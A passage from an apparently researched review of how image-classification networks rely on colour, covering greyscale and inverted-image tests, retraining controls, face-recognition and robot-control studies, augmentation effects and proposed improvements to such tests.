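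The four accuracies show how much each reversal lowers the score and whether the two losses add up. Suppose a network scores 90% on the originals, 80% with only the hue reversed and 50% with only the luminance reversed. If the losses add up, it should score 40% on negatives. A score of 50% would mean that reversing the hue did no further harm once the luminance was reversed. Testing only the originals and the negatives would give a single loss of 40 or 50 points, with no way to tell how much of it came from each reversal.

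Psychologists separated luminance from hue in this way in the 1990s, when Kemp, Pike and colleagues changed the two independently in colour pictures of faces (*Perception and Recognition of Normal and Negative Faces*). According to Sormaz and colleagues' summary, people recognised the faces less accurately when only the luminance was reversed, but no less accurately when only the hue was reversed, which turns a face blue-green. For natural scenes, by contrast, Oliva and Schyns found that wrong colours slowed people down even when luminance stayed the same.

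Networks have been given at least part of the same test. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reversed only the hue of photographs from the same 16 categories as in the 2017 greyscale test. They used a colour format based on the eye's light-sensitive cells, which has one value for luminance and two for colour, and changed the sign of the two colour values. Only 0.34% of pixels went out of range, by a tiny amount on average. Six people each saw 1,120 photographs, half of them with opposite colours, and each photograph was shown for a fifth of a second. Three networks classified photographs from the same categories.

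People and networks performed similarly on these images, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the change as comparatively minor, like converting images to greyscale. This fits the idea that reversed luminance causes most of the loss of accuracy on negatives. However, the 16 categories include no foods, so the test probably understates the effect of wrong hues on classes such as fruit.

No one seems to have published a test of a network on colour photographs with only their luminance reversed. The nearest substitute is the test on grey traffic signs, where inversion changes only luminance, but it used a different dataset and a network trained without colour. Together with the results on opposite colours, it suggests that networks are much more sensitive to reversed luminance than to reversed hue, but measuring the difference would require testing the same network on all four versions of the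 same images.

The networks in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and those tested on negatives were small and learned from narrow datasets. Their drops in accuracy should not be taken as estimates for current models, which learn from far more varied images. Turning images grey or reversing only their hue is a better way to measure any model's reliance on colour than inverting them, because both changes leave luminance almost intact.

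## How accurate are models trained without colour?

The grayscale test measures how much a trained network depends on colour, but not whether the task requires it. The network may have learned to rely on colour even though shape or texture would have worked almost as well. To find out, researchers train and test another network of the same design on grey images.

Testing a colour-trained network on grey images doesn't show whether the task requires colour or the network has only learned to depend on it. Singh and colleagues' ResNet-18, for example, fell from 92.0% on colour photographs of flowers to 16.9% on grey ones. If the same design could reach 90% after training on grey flowers, colour would hardly be necessary for the task, and the original network would have learned to depend on it anyway. If it could reach only 20%, most of the species would be hard to tell apart without colour.

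### Splitting the loss into two parts

Let A stand for accuracy, followed by one letter for the training images and one for the test images, with c for colour and g for grey. A(cg) is then the accuracy of a network trained in colour and tested in grey. The loss in the grayscale test splits as follows:

A(cc) − A(cg) = [A(cc) − A(gg)] + [A(gg) − A(cg)]

The equation is always true because the right-hand side only subtracts A(gg) and adds it back. The first bracket is the gain from colour, which is how much accuracy colour adds when the training and test images match. The second is the mismatch loss, which is how much worse a network does on grey images if it was trained only on colour ones.

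Suppose a network trained in colour scores 80% on colour images and 65% on grey ones, while a network trained in grey scores 77% on grey images. Of the 15-point fall, 3 points (80 − 77) are the gain from colour and 12 points (77 − 65) are the mismatch loss. Most of the fall therefore comes from how the first network learned, not from information missing from the grey images.

The loss in the fire-engine example can also be divided into two parts. The colour rule's accuracy fell from 90% to 50% in grey, a loss of 40 points. A model trained on grey images could still learn the shape rule, which scores 85%, so the gain from colour is 5 points and the mismatch loss is 35. Training in grey would not help with the lemons, limes and two kinds of pepper, because shape alone identifies only half of them. The gain from colour therefore accounts for the whole loss of 50 points.

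The mismatch loss has two possible causes. One is avoidable reliance on colour, when a network uses colour although another cue would have worked. The other is that grey images are unlike anything in the training set, which can cause errors even in a network that makes little use of hue.

Experiments with blurred images show that unfamiliar input can lower a network's accuracy even when it contains nearly all the information the task requires. Haisch and colleagues describe work by Neary-Zajiczek and others on breast tissue, including images from BreakHis. Networks retrained on strongly blurred BreakHis images were about 97% accurate, compared with 99% on sharp ones. Networks trained only on sharp images lost more accuracy when tested on blurred ones, because they had not learned to use the information that remained.

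### Tasks where colour adds little

Two experiments from earlier sections included networks trained on greyscale images, and in both the gain in accuracy from colour was small. Colour added 0.4 points on Hosseini and colleagues' traffic signs, although it is a deliberate part of many signs' design. It added 1.5 points on Rodrigues and colleagues' tissue images, where colour alone predicts most of the labels.

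Haisch and colleagues review two more comparisons in which colour helped little. When Dias and others segmented aerial photographs, using colour instead of grey images improved the weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly labelled pixels, by about 1.4% on one dataset and 1.0% on the other. Pei and others found no significant gain from colour when networks classified microscope images of a magnesium-lithium alloy.

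*The Shape of Events* allows a rough estimate of this accuracy for ImageNet. Its ordinary ResNet-34 scored 73.9% in colour and 62.5% in grey, but a network that learned from the labels and a grey-trained teacher scored 69.5% in grey. A network with a colour-trained teacher did hardly better in grey than the ordinary one, so having a teacher does not explain the improvement. If a ResNet-34 trained entirely on grey images could also reach at least 69.5%, the gain from colour would be at most 4.4 points, and the loss from testing a colour-trained network on grey images would be at least 7.

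The gain from colour can also depend on how researchers convert the images to greyscale. Srisermphoak and others, as summarised by Haisch and colleagues, developed a conversion for tissue images that accounts for how the three colour channels relate to each other before reducing them to one. Convolutional networks for segmentation did about as well on these images as on colour ones, and sometimes slightly better. Full colour gave better results on only one of three datasets. A standard luminance formula gave worse results than the new conversion, which did not help transformers, a different family of networks.

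However, a conversion of this kind may keep some colour information. It could give two colours of equal luminance different shades of grey, which the standard formula cannot do. A network that does well on such images can manage with one channel, but it may still rely on colour information.

### Face recognition in grey

Some of the most detailed retraining experiments are on faces. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a program compares two lists to decide whether they come from the same person. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers on 3.9 million colour photographs of about 205,000 people. They also trained the same designs on grey copies of the photographs and tested those networks on grey images.

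The table shows results with ArcFace, a common training objective for face recognition. The standard figure is the average accuracy on five sets of face pairs. IJB-B is a harder test, and its figure is the share of matching pairs that the model accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 non-matching pairs.

| Network | Standard, colour | Standard, grey | IJB-B, colour | IJB-B, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
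| ResNet-18 | 96.38% | 96.24% | 93.12% | 92.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28% | 97.34% | 95.16% | 95.19% |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45% | 97.44% | 95.71% | 95.66% |

The two deeper networks were about as accurate in grey as in colour, differing by at most 0.06 points. ResNet-18 lost 0.14 points on the standard tests and 0.42 on IJB-B. With AdaFace, another training objective, ResNet-18 lost 0.71 points on IJB-B and ResNet-101 lost 0.12.

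The evidence is weak for ResNet-18's 0.14-point loss, which Bhatta and colleagues count as statistically significant. They trained the colour version five times and the grey version once, and they tested for significance as if the grey result had no random variation. The five colour results had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, so a single run could plausibly fall 0.14 points below their average by chance. The loss on IJB-B is six times the standard deviation for that benchmark, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

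The researchers suggest that shallow networks depend more on simple features such as colour because they cannot represent complex features as well as deep networks can. The gain from colour therefore depends partly on the network. On the same photographs, colour helped a small network slightly and a large one hardly at all.

Deep face networks trained in colour also seem to have almost no mismatch loss. Bhatta and colleagues took pairs of photographs from the MORPH collection and compared a colour-trained network's similarity scores for the colour and grey versions. The scores correlated at about 0.97, and neither version consistently scored higher. The pattern was the same for African-American and Caucasian men and women. A commercial face matcher gave similar results, with a correlation of about 0.96. These are similarity scores rather than accuracies, but a large loss in accuracy would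 be surprising when the scores change so little.

### Testing grey-trained networks on colour images

Some studies instead report A(gc), the accuracy of a network trained in grey and tested in colour. A(gc) does not appear in the equation, but if it is as high as the accuracy of a network trained and tested in colour, then colour is not necessary for that level of accuracy.

Bhatta and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 trained on greyscale images scored 97.48% on colour photographs in the standard tests, while one trained on colour images scored 97.45%. For ResNet-18, the figures were 96.13% with greyscale training and 96.38% with colour. *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia*, a shorter paper by Bhatta, Mery and colleagues from the same group, compared ResNet-50 networks in the same way and found average accuracies within about 0.2 points of each other.

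Networks trained on grey images may cope well with colour images because colour images still contain luminance. Colour-trained networks have more difficulty with grey images, which lack the chroma they may need. According to Bhatta and colleagues' summary, Buhrmester and others also found that switching to colour images had little effect on grey-trained networks, but that colour-trained networks often made more errors on grey images.

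The first layer helps explain this for faces. Bhatta and colleagues stored the grey training images with three equal channels, and the network learned nearly identical weights for each channel. When the network receives a colour photograph, its first layer in effect adds the red, green and blue values, much like turning the photograph grey.

### Why colour adds so little for faces

Colour may not help to identify people in these datasets because it varies so much between photographs of the same person. Bhatta and colleagues chose 200 people from the training set, with ten photographs each, and calculated the average skin colour in every photograph. They then checked whether each photograph's closest match in skin colour showed the same person. This happened more often than expected by chance when they compared only a few people, but the rate approached chance as they added more people.

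Even the colour-trained networks made little use of colour in their first layer. In ResNet-50, this layer has 64 filters, each a small grid of weights for red, green and blue. About a third of the filters had weights close to zero, and most of the others had similar weights for all three colours. The researchers then trained a version with only one first-layer filter, which can pass on just one value for each position in the image. Its learned weights were close to those in the standard formula for luminance, and it reached 97.25% accuracy, compared with 97.28% for the version with 64 filters.

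The researchers also considered whether grey photographs in the training data had taught the networks to ignore colour. In three popular training sets, between 34% and 60% of the people have at least one grey photograph. But in Bhatta and colleagues' shorter paper, removing these photographs only lowered the accuracy of a colour-trained ResNet-50 from 97.43% to 97.38%.

Grey images also take up less storage, so Bhatta and colleagues used the saved space to increase the training set to 5.5 million grey photographs. A ResNet-101 trained on this larger set scored 95.97% on IJB-B, slightly above the colour-trained network's 95.71%. The grey set had more photographs in the same disk space, so the improvement probably comes from the extra data.

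These results may not apply to other tasks. Bhatta and colleagues note that colour matters for some kinds of object recognition and might help with faces too if every photograph had the same lighting and background.

### Learning in grey first

A network can also learn from grey images first and then from colour ones. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* to study why people recognise black-and-white pictures so well. Newborn babies have poor colour vision, so they may first learn to recognise things mainly by luminance and only later use colour as well.

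Researchers trained one version of AlexNet on grey images and then colour images, a second only on colour images, and a third on colour images and then grey ones. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, the version that started with grey images recognised both kinds accurately and also coped with other colour changes. The colour-only version did well on colour images but poorly on grey or hue-shifted ones.

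The network trained on colour images and then on grey ones helps to show whether the order matters or whether training on both kinds of image is enough. MIT News reports that it recognised grey images less well than the network that started with grey. Yale Scientific's *Hue’s the Thing…* instead describes it as very good with grey images but no longer good with colour ones. In both accounts, starting with grey worked better overall.

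MIT News also reports that networks first trained on grey images learned to use luminance and changed little when colour images were introduced, because their existing approach still worked. This suggests that a network may keep using cues it learned early even after colour becomes available. If so, starting with grey images could avoid some reliance on colour without giving up colour images altogether.

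A later study combined grey images with low resolution, since newborns also see little detail. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a modified AlexNet on ImageNet, each for 200 passes through the data. They trained one on sharp colour images throughout, and the other on grey, low-resolution images for the first 100 passes and sharp colour images for the rest. They repeated the training five times with different random starting weights.

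The second network's first-layer units were less sensitive to colour, even after 100 passes in full colour. Its internal responses also changed less when an image turned grey. When shape and texture conflicted, it favoured shape much more often than the other network did. Removing fewer than a quarter of its first-layer units, starting with those least sensitive to colour, eliminated this preference. But the early images lacked both colour and fine detail, so the main comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from the lack of colour.

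Starting with degraded images might also help when a cue is misleading. *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks* describes networks trained first on grey, blurred images and then on images with gradually more colour and detail. It reports that they learned to recognise images without relying on attributes that only happened to correlate with the labels in the training data.

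### Do people who gain sight late rely more on colour?

The idea of training networks on grey images before colour ones came from a study of people. Vogelsang and colleagues tested ten children who were born blind and had gained sight through surgery months or years earlier. Their recognition worsened markedly when the researchers removed colour from the pictures, while children of similar ages with normal sight showed no such loss. The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024) gives the participants' ages as 8 to 26, so some were young adults.

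The researchers proposed that the late-sighted children relied too much on colour because they had missed the early period of poor colour vision. When the children gained sight, their eyes were already mature enough for good colour vision.

In *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, Wallis and Martin (2025) reanalysed the data and disagreed with the original conclusion. Some participants with normal sight had scored close to 100%, which left little room for colour to improve their results. The original analysis compared the groups' changes in percentage points, but Wallis and Martin argue that a 5-point change means more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

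They used odds instead, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A rise from 50% to 55% increases the odds from 1 to about 1.2. A rise from 94% to 99% increases them from about 16 to 99, because the error rate falls from 6% to 1%. On a scale based on odds, the data were 3 to 33 times as likely if colour helped both groups equally as if it helped one group more.

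The choice of scale is open to dispute. Henrik Singmann, one of the paper's referees, said he did not consider this model necessarily better than the original test. Wallis and Martin acknowledged that the conclusion depends on which model one finds more suitable. The *Journal of Robustness Reports* accepted their paper in December 2025.

An earlier draft by Wallis and Martin also pointed out that all participants saw the grey pictures before the colour ones, so they may have done better in colour partly because they had already seen the pictures. This could have helped the late-sighted group more, because people who already score close to 100% cannot improve much. Wallis and Martin removed the point from the final version because it was not about the statistical analysis.

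The AlexNet results do not depend on whether late-sighted children rely more on colour. If these children do not, the results give weaker support to the proposed account of how human vision develops.

### Random colour changes during training

Researchers more often use colour changes throughout training than start with grey images. Random grayscale converts a randomly chosen share of the training images to grey. Colour jitter, the colour augmentation that Singh and colleagues used, changes the colours of each image by random amounts. The labels stay the same, so the network has to give the same answer despite the change.

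If we turn 20% of the training images in the fire-engine example grey, the colour rule is right for 90% of the colour images and 50% of the grey ones. Its accuracy over the whole training set is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. The shape rule still scores 85%, so the network gets higher training accuracy by learning shape than by learning colour.

But a network could do better still by using colour whenever an image has colour and shape whenever it is grey. Its training accuracy would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85 = 89%. Its accuracy would fall only from 90% to 85% in the grayscale test, so the mismatch loss would disappear. But it would label every blue fire engine a van, and in the region where only 30% of fire engines are red, it would score the same 60% as the original colour rule. A small loss on grey images after training with random grayscale is therefore not good evidence that a network can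 classify objects with the wrong colours.

Colour jitter works differently because it keeps the images in colour but makes the colours less reliable. If jitter gave every vehicle a random hue, red would no longer distinguish fire engines from vans, and the network would have to use shape. In practice, the changes are usually smaller, so colour is still somewhat useful as a cue.

When networks learn from unlabelled photographs, colour changes also help stop them from matching images by colour alone. SimCLR, a method published by Chen, Kornblith and others in 2020, takes two random crops from each photograph. It trains the network to give similar outputs for crops from the same photograph and different outputs for crops from different ones. Two crops of a brown dog on a lawn might show its head and its tail, but both would contain a lot of brown and green. If the colours were left unchanged,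 the network could match the crops by their colour histograms without learning anything about dogs.

SimCLR therefore changes the colours of each crop separately, sometimes turning it grey, so that their colour histograms match less closely. In this case, the training task itself creates the shortcut, which would exist even if colour were unrelated to the kinds of object in the photographs.

Strong colour changes can also remove information that a task requires. If the program shifts a lemon's hue to green but keeps the label "lemon", the network learns to ignore the main difference between lemons and limes. The robot-control model that succeeded equally well in colour and grey may have learned to ignore colour in a similar way.

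## What can these tests not show, and how can they be improved?

Accuracy may fall when the colours of test images are altered because the images become too unlike those the network was trained on, so a fall does not prove that the network relies on colour. A network that has learned to ignore colour, even where a task requires it, may keep the same accuracy, so a stable score does not prove that it understands what it sees.

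### Accuracy can fall because images are unfamiliar

Unfamiliar images alone can cause a large loss, as they did when the network trained on grey traffic signs had to classify negatives.

Researchers who try to explain networks' answers have the same problem. Many explanation methods produce an importance map, which scores each pixel by how much it influenced the answer. Researchers often check a map by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with a plain colour and measuring how far accuracy falls. But an image with many replaced pixels is unlike the training images, so accuracy may fall even if the map is wrong.

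To avoid this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called remove-and-retrain:

1. Make an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images.
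4. Repeat this for shares from 10% to 90%, training five networks each time.

The new networks were trained on images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried useful information. As a control, the researchers removed the same share of pixels at random. Removing the pixels that a good map picks out should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

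The random control shows how misleading the test can be without retraining. A ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.5% when the researchers replaced 90% of the pixels at random. Networks trained on such images scored 63.53%. So about 13 points of the 76-point fall came from missing information, and the other 63 from the mismatch between training and test images. The loss in a grayscale test has the same two sources.

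Hooker and colleagues also tried the method on synthetic data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 useless features first. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, as if those features had mattered, but it stayed level with retraining until all 12 were gone.

On real photographs, many popular importance maps did no better than random choice. But retraining produces a different network from the one the researchers set out to explain, and the new network may use information that the original ignored. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the method favours blurry importance maps.

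Training a network on greyscale images of birds shows what a network can learn without colour, but it doesn't show which cues a network trained on colour images uses.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, examined the mistakes networks make when part of an image is missing. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares 16 pixels wide and blacked some out. A ResNet-50 then gave answers such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often. For example, it labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle when random squares were black. The black squares look a little like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the alteration instead of the visible parts of the worm.

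The researchers call this distortion missingness bias. The ResNet-50 often changed its answer even when they removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

This bias also makes explanations less reliable. LIME, a widely used explanation method, covers different regions of an image and scores each region by its effect on the model's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight covering colours. For the ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important under different colours agreed little better than regions chosen at random would.

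Two repairs worked: training the ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, and using a vision transformer instead. A vision transformer is a kind of network that processes an image as a set of separate squares, so the researchers could leave squares out instead of painting them black. The transformer then kept its original answers for much longer as they removed more squares.

The grayscale test is meant to remove colour, but for some objects it may work more like a test with wrong colours. An ordinary network needs a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, and three equal values mean that the pixel is grey, not that its colour is unknown. A network may therefore treat a grey lemon like an object that really is grey, such as a stone.

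Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a way to measure the bias. If pₖ is the share of original images that a model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share of altered images that it assigns to that class, then

bias = Σ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

The result is 0 if the model predicts each class as often after the change as before it. It grows as the answers shift towards particular classes.

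However, such a shift can come from reliance on colour rather than from unfamiliar images. In the fire-engine example, the colour rule labels half of the vehicles as fire engines when the images are in colour and none when they are grey. The bias is then log 2, or about 0.69, and all of it comes from reliance on colour. The measure works best when the removed part should not have affected the answer, and researchers cannot assume this about colour.

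Sridhar and colleagues also offer a cheap repair. They leave the network unchanged and add a small correction to its output scores z:

corrected scores = Wz + b

The method fits W and b so that the corrected answers on altered inputs match the network's answers on the original inputs as closely as possible. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias and often matched or outperformed retraining.

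The same correction could be useful for colour, although the image tests used black squares rather than greyscale conversion. If it restored much of a network's accuracy on new grey images, the network's outputs must still have contained the information needed for those correct answers. The correction could not help the colour rule, which produces the same output for every grey vehicle.

### A robot model that passed the grayscale test

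*Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, the 2026 robot-control study, shows why an unchanged score can be just as misleading. Its goal was to make robots less sensitive to lighting. In simulation, the study used a search program to find the most harmful settings for a coloured spotlight. This spotlight reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to zero on all three sets of tasks.

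They then trained another SmolVLA with strong colour augmentation, which shifted hues by up to 180° in either direction and varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. This version did almost as well under the spotlight as in normal light. It also passed the grayscale test, as the table of success rates shows.

| Simulated tasks | Ordinary training, colour | Ordinary training, grey | Colour augmentation, colour | Colour augmentation, grey |
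|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

These tasks seldom depend on colour, so although the results clearly favour colour augmentation, they could not show whether the model still used colour when necessary.

The researchers tested this with a real robot arm. In one task, the robot had to put a red ball into a black bin, with no other ball present. In another, a written instruction told it whether to pick a red ball or a blue ball of the same shape. They also trained a third version of SmolVLA with colour augmentation that left the hue unchanged.

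The robot attempted the one-ball task 40 times and the two-ball task 80 times. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many attempts in normal light failed because the robot grasped the wrong ball.

| Training | One ball | Two balls | Two balls, spotlight | Wrong ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5% | 78.8% | 21.3% | 2 of 80 |
| Colour augmentation | 77.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% | 37 of 80 |
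| Augmentation without hue changes | 85.0% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0 of 80 |

After training with full colour augmentation, the robot succeeded with the right ball 39 times and grasped the wrong one 37 times, about what would happen if it chose at random. After ordinary training, it succeeded 63 times and grasped the wrong ball twice. The success rates with two balls have margins of error of about 10 points, so the 30-point gap between the two training methods is very unlikely to be due to chance.

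Full colour augmentation seemed to help in the task with one ball, although the margins there were about 15 points. A benchmark with only that task would not have shown the damage the augmentation did in other tasks.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers trained the real-robot models separately from the simulated ones, so no single model both passed the grayscale test and failed with the two balls. The results were also much less clear for π0.5, a larger model. It succeeded with two balls in 47.5% of attempts after ordinary training, 40.0% after full colour augmentation and 51.3% after augmentation without hue changes. Even with ordinary training, it picked the wrong ball almost as often as the right one, so augmentation could not have reduced its use of colour by much. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training is the cause.

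### Other cues can replace colour

A network that does well without colour may rely on texture, the background or some other cue that also fails outside the benchmark. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) argue that making a network less dependent on one shortcut can make it more dependent on another.

One of their examples is a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the validation ones do. When the researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The network had learned to associate the watermark with cartons.

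Training on stylised images makes texture a less reliable cue. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained this way, compared with 40 points for a standard ResNet-50. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the network trained on stylised images relied less on texture but more on the watermark. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of cartons, so the difference is six photographs and could be due to chance. The watermark also lowered this network's overall accuracy by 17.3 points, less than the 26.7 points for the standard network.

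Their other dataset, UrbanCars, gives the researchers more control. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The test images contain every combination of car, background and object type equally often. Li and colleagues report that methods for reducing reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other. They did not test colour this way, but a network that has stopped using colour could similarly depend more on the background.

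A network can also use one cue when another is missing, such as a tiger's stripes when its orange fur is not visible. Burgert and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained only on small collections of photographs. When they cut the flower pictures into many pieces and shuffled them, the network kept a comparatively large share of its accuracy. They suggest that such networks use texture and colour instead when shape is badly damaged.

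### Easy images and averages hide losses

The choice of test images affects how much accuracy a network can lose, and Burgert and colleagues probably missed some of the losses because they used confidently classified photographs.

Their scoring rule, which required a probability above one half for the right category, also lowered the standard ResNet-50's relative accuracy in grey. It rose from 0.924 to 0.944 when they instead accepted the category with the highest probability. The network therefore still ranked the right category first for some grey photographs, but gave it a lower probability. Reporting these probabilities alongside accuracy would reveal such changes even on easy images. Including photographs that the network only just classifies correctly in colour would also help.

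Average accuracy can also hide large losses on a few classes. If a network lost all its accuracy on 20 of ImageNet's thousand classes and none on the others, its average would fall by at most two percentage points. The ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' study scored 76% overall but only 48% on ordinary photographs of cartons, which lacked the watermark it had learned to associate with cartons.

### Training can resemble the test

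A network may do well on altered images because it was trained on images altered in similar ways. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this can happen even when researchers exclude the test alteration from training.

In one experiment, networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images altered in various ways, then tested on images with motion blur. None of the training images had motion blur, but networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better than a network trained on clean images. Colour changes did not help. The training method sometimes overlaid several altered copies of an image, and copies shifted by different amounts look like a blur.

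Mintun and colleagues then measured how similar different image alterations are. They passed original and altered images through a network and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer, counting two alterations as similar if they changed this layer in similar ways. They compared 512 combinations of training alterations with 15 test alterations. For 12 of the 15, networks tended to make fewer errors if their training had included a similar alteration, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

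Only a small share of the training images had to resemble the test images to improve results. Methods designed to make networks robust did considerably worse on a new set of image alterations unlike the usual ones, although some still helped.

This is another reason not to rely on the grayscale test alone when a network's training included random grayscale or colour jitter. Burgert and colleagues mention a similar problem with shuffled images, which resemble those from a training method that blanks out squares.

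Testing with a less familiar alteration can help to expose the problem, as negatives did for Le and Kayal's network trained with colour shifts.

### Repairs and where researchers have tried them

The table pairs each problem with a possible repair.

| Problem | Repair | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images are unfamiliar | A control alteration of the same size | Hooker and colleagues removed random pixels |
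| The network has not learned from altered images | Retraining on them | Several groups, with grey traffic signs, tissue and faces |
| The new colours do not occur in reality | Recolouring within an object's natural range | Not in the channel-swap and hue-rotation experiments above |
| The task does not require colour | Test pairs that differ only in colour | *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* used red and blue balls |
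| Other cues replace colour | Changing several cues, separately and together | Burgert and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Training resembles the test | Adding an alteration unlike the training | Mintun and colleagues |
| Averages hide classes | Results by class, with margins of error | Burgert and colleagues compared classes, but without margins |

#### Controls of the same size

A control for the grayscale test should change an image about as much as turning it grey does, but keep the chroma. For example, a brown pixel with values (140, 100, 90) has a luminance of about 111. If we treat the values as coordinates, the grey pixel (111, 111, 111) is about 37 units away. Adding 22 to each value of the brown pixel gives (162, 122, 112), a lighter brown with the same chroma, about 38 units away. If a network loses 10 points of accuracy on grey images and 2 on the lighter ones, the size of the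 change probably does not explain most of the loss on grey images.

But equal distances do not make two images equally unfamiliar. Photographs often vary in brightness, while few are grey. Mintun and colleagues' measure of similarity might match alterations better, but it predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness, so it may not suit this control.

Another control is to make the same change to images of objects without a typical colour, as Tanaka and Presnell did in their experiments with people. Suppose turning images grey lowers a network's accuracy by 30 points on fruit and 5 on furniture. If grey images of both groups are equally unfamiliar to the network, the 25-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of losing a typical colour than the full 30 points.

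#### Natural colours

A network that fails on blue strawberries may never encounter one in use. A more useful test would include strawberries in their real colours, from pale green to dark red, and cars in any common paint colour. Channel swaps sometimes produce realistic colours by accident, as with the minivans in Wagner and colleagues' test.

Recolouring objects deliberately takes more work, because someone has to separate each object from its background and decide which colours are normal for its class. The recoloured object should also keep its shading, so that its apparent shape stays the same.

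The successful training method for the robots limits colour changes in a similar way. It varies saturation and brightness, as lighting can, but keeps hue fixed, so a red ball does not turn blue. The researchers also tried versions that kept another property fixed as well as hue, or used smaller changes. Robots trained with these versions never picked the wrong ball in normal light. With smaller changes, however, the success rate under the spotlight was 45.0%, compared with 88.8% for the full method.

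#### Pairs that differ only in colour

Suppose a test contains two pictures of the same fruit, identical except that one is coloured as a lemon and the other as a lime. A model that ignores colour has to give both pictures the same answer, so it can get one right (50% accuracy) but never both. If the pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, this model scores 0%, while random guessing between the two labels scores 25% on average.

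The test also needs pairs in which colour should not change the answer, such as a red van and a blue van. A model that ignores colour can do well on the vans but fails on the fruit, and a model that follows only colour can do the opposite. To do well on both, a model has to use colour for the fruit and ignore it for the vans. A grayscale test cannot check this, and it cannot rule out that a model infers an object's typical colour from its shape.

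Researchers can make such tests harder by using more similar colours. The robot researchers repeated their task with red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. In 40 attempts per model in normal light, SmolVLA succeeded 65.0% of the time after ordinary training, 50.0% after full colour augmentation and 82.5% after augmentation without hue changes. Three of the seven failures after augmentation without hue changes came from picking the wrong object, so keeping the hue fixed did not eliminate this error.

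#### Results by class

Results for single classes need margins of error because classes often contain few test images. If a network gets 25 of a class's 50 ImageNet validation images right, its accuracy is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%.

When researchers test the same images in colour and grey, they should also report how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose a network gets 40 of 50 images right in colour and 32 in grey, a fall of 16 percentage points. It may have lost eight correct answers and gained none, or lost 14 and gained six. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time in the first case and about 12% of the time in the second, so the first is much stronger evidence that grey images are harder.

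Testing a thousand classes separately also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 50 classes would appear affected even if the alteration affected none of them. Researchers can use a stricter threshold, or identify the classes that appear affected on one set of images and check them on another. Checking on new images would be useful for the surprising classes in Burgert and colleagues' results, such as sunglasses and coffeepots.

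## When does reliance on colour make accuracy overstate generalisation?

A model's reliance on colour makes standard accuracy overstate generalisation if colour predicts the labels less well, or differently, where the model is used than in the benchmark. This happened in the fire-engine example, in the region where few fire engines were red. In a region where every fire engine is red and the vans are unchanged, the colour rule would score 95%, so the benchmark would understate the rule's accuracy there.

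### When is colour a legitimate cue?

Colour is a legitimate cue if the cause of its link to the label is also present where the model will be used. Many fruits change colour as they ripen because their pigments change, and this happens on any farm that grows the same variety. But if one hospital's tumour images are unusually purple, the cause may be that hospital's chemicals or scanner, which may differ at another hospital.

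Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, similarly distinguish colour as a property of the object from colour caused by accidental recording conditions, such as the lighting. An orange's colour helps identify the fruit, and a green skin suggests it is unripe. Cars, by contrast, come in many colours, and a model trained mostly on red ones may have trouble recognising the same car in blue.

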